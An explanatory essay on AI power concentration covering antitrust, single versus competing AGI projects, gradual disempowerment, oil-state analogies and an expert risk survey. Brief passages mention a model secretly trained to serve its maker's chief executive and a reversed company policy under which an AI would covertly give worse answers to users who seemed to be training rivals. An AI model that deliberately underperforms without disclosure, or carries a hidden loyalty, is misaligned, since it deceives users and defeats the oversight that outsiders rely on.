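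By October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" here means trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, though they too wanted safety talks under a suitable structure. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

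Smaller changes might be enough for much of the work. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. Congress has given similar treatment to registered joint research projects since 1984. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Trump's signature on the September accord doesn't by itself give companies that defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't excuse a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that government officials had known of it and approved.

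A speed limit set by Congress itself would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement. Fines and inspections could also make cheating less attractive than under a private promise. The companies could lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust law, even if they expected it to hurt their competitors.

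## Whether several powerful groups are better than one for everyone else

An agreement among AI companies to slow down, or a law they lobby for together, would probably keep several of them in business. People outside those companies might welcome that, since rivals can restrain each other and a sole ruler answers to nobody. But rivals also race and fight, and once AI can do nearly all work, a group of them might find it as easy to ignore everyone else as a single ruler would.

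### What outsiders gain from rivalry

Some plans for governing AI would merge the main Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several competing ones. The researchers think it is very unclear which would be better, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power.

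Rivals have the skill and the motive to expose one another. Few people could tell whether a model had been secretly trained to serve its maker's chief executive, and many of them work for competing companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. If the two companies merged, their experts would have a shared reputation to protect and less reason to publish such findings.

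Competition also gets the technology to more people. A project with no rivals could keep its best AI to itself, which would widen the gap between it and everyone else. It would probably be closer to the government too, because a president has limited time for AI developers and could give all of it to one. Forethought expects this closeness to make the project and the government less independent of each other.

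A government could keep some of the benefits of competition in a single project by requiring it to license its models to many companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. It could also forbid the project to lobby or buy media companies. But whoever controlled the project might later drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors loses business if its service is bad. Forethought's researchers had not seen a plan for a single project that seemed close to robust enough. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

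People can sometimes leave one ruler for another. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict that had protected France's Protestants, the Huguenots, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled. Within weeks the Elector of Brandenburg offered them tax relief and freedom of worship, and about 20,000 settled in his lands. If one ruler had controlled all of Europe, the Huguenots would have had nowhere nearby to go. But the Elector had practical reasons to be generous, because his territories had lost much of their population in the Thirty Years' War and many Huguenots were skilled craftsmen.

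Having several rulers can also let more values shape the future, because each ruler may protect something that the others don't care about. Rivals can safely contradict one another, while a sole ruler hears mostly from people who depend on him and so may never learn that he is wrong.

A handful of rulers adds very little variety, however. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has some moral insight that almost everyone else lacks, as the earliest opponents of slavery did, and that one in a million would destroy civilisation if he had the means. If *N* rulers were a random sample of humanity, the chance of having at least one person of a type with frequency *p* would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

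| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one has the insight | Chance that at least one is a destroyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, the chance of having the insight without a destroyer is highest with somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 rulers. Four rival owners are almost as far from that range as a dictator. They are also unlikely to be a random sample, since the heads of AI companies have more in common with one another than four strangers would. The last column matters only if one ruler can do irreparable damage before the others stop him.

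### What rivalry costs them

A close race leaves less time for testing, and people who never chose to take part bear much of the risk. Forethought's researchers agree but think merging the projects would reduce racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and a government could regulate several projects without merging them. Companies may also compete to look safer, to the extent that customers can tell the difference.

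People who agree about the effects of concentrated power can still disagree about whether to concentrate it, because they differ on how dangerous the technology is. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI with goals of its own below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that chance by a quarter but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent would reject the merger, because it removes only 2 points of risk. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent would accept the merger, because it removes 10.

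A Western merger wouldn't end the race with China either. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. If the American government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find pausing politically difficult.

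Dangerous technology is harder to contain when several groups have it. If four projects each have a 10 per cent chance of having a model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are unrelated, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A single project with equally good security would have a 10 per cent chance. But it would be a more tempting target, and a very large project has more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. Forethought's researchers therefore aren't sure that merging the projects would make theft less likely.

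How much containment matters depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If defenders with similar AI can stop most attacks, society can survive one reckless developer, much as it survives criminals. It can also survive one flawed AI system and learn from the failure before building the next, whereas a world run by a single system might not get a second attempt. But if one attacker with an engineered disease could kill millions before anyone responded, every additional group with the technology would add to the danger, even if most of them were responsible.

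Rivals may also fight, and many of the people killed are often outsiders. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union instead. But the same rivalry brought weapons to both sides of Angola's civil war, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. Trying to end such a rivalry by taking sole control could be even worse. As *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out, countries with nuclear weapons might attack a project they expected to give someone else control of the world.

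Peace among rivals doesn't always help outsiders. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up all of Poland-Lithuania. Each worried that the others would grow stronger, and they kept the balance by sharing out the territory. Three AI developers could likewise settle their differences at the expense of people who had no part in the talks.

### Why the number of rulers may not matter once AI replaces labour

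The Elector of Brandenburg took in refugees partly because he needed workers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho suggests that AI could end the need for workers altogether. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be bad enough to deserve attention.

In Carvalho's account, European elites gave ordinary people votes and a share of the wealth in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes, which would have stopped production. They also had an interest in public schools and health care because educated, healthy workers produced more. If AI and robots do the work, strikes and sickness in the population won't cost the owners money, and an army of machines won't need recruits. Even a feudal lord depended on the peasants who grew his food and the steward who ran his estate, so Carvalho thinks a society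 without this dependence could be harsher than feudalism.

Taxation could weaken as well. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays wages and buys food and clothes, and the government taxes these transactions. The family could instead use the factory to make robots that farm its land, sew its clothes and clean its house. It would live as well as before, but there would be hardly any sales or wages to tax. (The government could still tax the land and the robots, if it were strong enough to collect.)

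AI could also make revolt less likely to succeed. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases helped suppress it.

This argument doesn't depend on how many companies sell AI. If AI became cheap and anyone could run it, the leading developers would lose much of their power over the economy, but every owner of a factory or farm could still replace their workers. Workers who left one employer would find that its rivals preferred machines too.

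The argument is weakest where it assumes that owners with no material need for people would have no reason to look after them. Supporting everyone could become very cheap. If the economy grew to ten times its present size, a tenth of its output would give everybody today's average income. Owners might pay that out of kindness or national feeling, or to avoid trouble. But the low cost doesn't guarantee that they would. Rich countries give only about 0.3 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, although many people in poor countries die for lack of cheap food and medicine.

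Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar comparison, but expects some redistribution and doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, she described how democracy could survive in name only. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the largest benefits, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

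These oligarchs could be rivals. Hadshar also describes a milder version in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds the power, but elections still don't matter much. In both versions people have lost what she considers their most secure asset, which is labour that others need and can't simply take from them. They may live comfortably, but they can't go on strike if the payments stop.

One part of Hadshar's scenario fits the United States badly, because voters choose most American candidates in primary elections and a few party insiders with biased software couldn't easily control the nominations. Donors can influence who has enough money to run, but in 2026 the AI industry's candidates did badly in competitive general elections. The scenario could happen only if voters no longer cared about such questions or couldn't find out what was happening.

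Carvalho and Hadshar both describe rulers who benefit when other people lose influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence even if no ruler wanted them to. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government that waits for people to approve every decision may fall behind one that lets AI decide. Each choice makes sense for whoever makes it, but together these choices leave people with less and less influence. Eventually, even the owners might be unable to reverse them without losing to a competitor.

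If Kulveit and colleagues are right, rivalry is part of the problem. A monopolist could keep human staff out of kindness and accept a lower profit, while a company in a close race might go bankrupt doing the same. The pressure also increases as growth speeds up. Suppose two equal countries could both grow by 3 per cent a year, but one gives up a tenth of its growth to keep people in charge. After 20 years the other country's economy is 6 per cent larger, which the slower country could easily tolerate. If AI raises the possible growth rate to 30 per cent and the slower country still gives up a tenth of it, the other country's economy is 60 per cent larger after 20 years, which could decide a war.

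### Whether votes and law can outlast economic dependence

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't need their people's work. By Hadshar's figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, about 70 per cent in the Gulf states and about 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. Hadshar suggests this may be because Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, in which case existing democracies could hope to stay democratic too. But it may instead be because Norway depends less on oil, which would be worrying, since she expects nearly all government revenue to come from AI eventually.

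Venezuela's history suggests that even heavy dependence on oil doesn't destroy a democracy quickly. The country held competitive elections for four decades after 1958, although oil often supplied more than half of the government's revenue. Its democracy eroded only after Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998. Studies of many countries disagree about oil's effect. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, oil-rich autocracies have been less likely than others to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

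Alaska may be the most informative case. For decades the state got more than 80 per cent of its general revenue from oil, and it abolished its personal income tax in 1980. Alaskans kept their votes and used them to defend the yearly payment every resident receives from the state's oil fund. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising larger payments. This looks a little like Hadshar's contest over benefits, but it also shows that people can keep a share of public money when the government hardly needs their taxes. Alaska, however, is protected by federal courts and the constitution of a much larger country, and no nation could count on such protection.

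All of these governments still needed some people. When Venezuela's oil workers joined a strike against Chávez in December 2002, oil production collapsed within weeks. Chávez stayed in power and dismissed about 18,000 of them, but he had to hire others. An oil state also needs police and soldiers who will obey. AI could remove the need for these workers, police and soldiers too, so the history of oil states can't show whether votes would survive once that need is gone.

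Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that retired and unemployed people already vote, and that governments pay attention to them even though they produce little. This is a fair point against the idea that political rights depend only on economic usefulness. But retired people are a weak test of that idea, because they have savings and live among workers who expect to grow old. Hadshar replied that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read.

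The law can also protect people who have nothing to offer in return, as when courts rule in favour of prisoners. But courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems took over that work, the protection would depend on whether they obeyed the courts or the people controlling the AI. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra wants developers to train models to follow the law.

People may resist before they lose their leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He says their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. In his view, people respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done, so the largest upheavals could come before the most advanced systems exist.

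The backlash against data centres in the 2026 elections fits this prediction. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. It probably has the best chance while strikes still hurt employers and armies still need soldiers. If people strengthen votes and laws during that period, these could last long after employers stop depending on workers, but they would be much harder to win back afterwards.

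### How 272 experts rated the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

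The experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

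| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

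The experts seem to think that precautions would help more with racing than with concentrated power, since precautions cut their estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half for racing but by only about two-fifths for centralisation. This gives some support to Forethought's view that regulating several projects is better than merging them, but the support is weak because different groups of experts rated the two risks and each expert had to imagine the precautions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation without precautions is 12.1 to 24.8 per cent.

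The 18 per cent covers a wider range of outcomes than an oligarchy taking over by 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or worldwide authoritarian rule, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than Nvidia's market value can fall in a bad week. The definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and did not distinguish between one powerful group and several. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

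### What makes several rulers useful to outsiders

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, judges private power by whether the people affected by it can get an explanation, negotiate terms, switch to another provider or seek redress. He thinks the danger to their rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Adding providers directly changes only how hard each one is to replace, and it may not change even that, because competing models may run on the same company's computers.

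Leaving also has little effect if every supplier has the same fault, a problem the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Suppose four AI companies all misuse their customers' data, and each loses 12 customers a month over it. If those customers spread themselves evenly over the other three companies, each company also gains 12 a month, four from each rival, so none loses business overall. Under a monopoly, the same people would have had to stay and protest, which might have achieved more.

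So leaving works best when at least one rival is really different, as Brandenburg was for the Huguenots, and wants newcomers. For AI, the alternative could be an open-weight model that a hospital runs on its own machines, or a service owned by the public. Carvalho also wants democratic countries outside the United States to develop their own AI so they don't depend on American companies.

People who can't leave a company need some way to contest its decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Having a choice of four masters would make that person only a little freer. Pettit thinks people are free under a government when they can effectively challenge what it does, and the same test suits a company whose rules they can't avoid.

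Challenging an AI company's decisions usually takes technical skill. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could make its AI give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, without telling them. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. He wants universities, governments and companies to build a shared research centre with enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI, so that scientists can study it without joining one of a few companies.

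Outsiders also need to be able to replace the people in charge. Competition between companies doesn't let them do this, since Meta's customers can all leave but can't vote Mark Zuckerberg out. Elections do, as long as the winners control the decisions that matter. Carvalho would supplement elections with sortition, choosing some legislators at random from the population so that no rich group could decide in advance who held those seats. Ancient Athens used sortition for its councils and juries. Legislators chosen this way might know little about policy, but he expects AI to make human expertise less important in government. They would then have to rely on AI for advice, so it would matter a great deal who had trained it.
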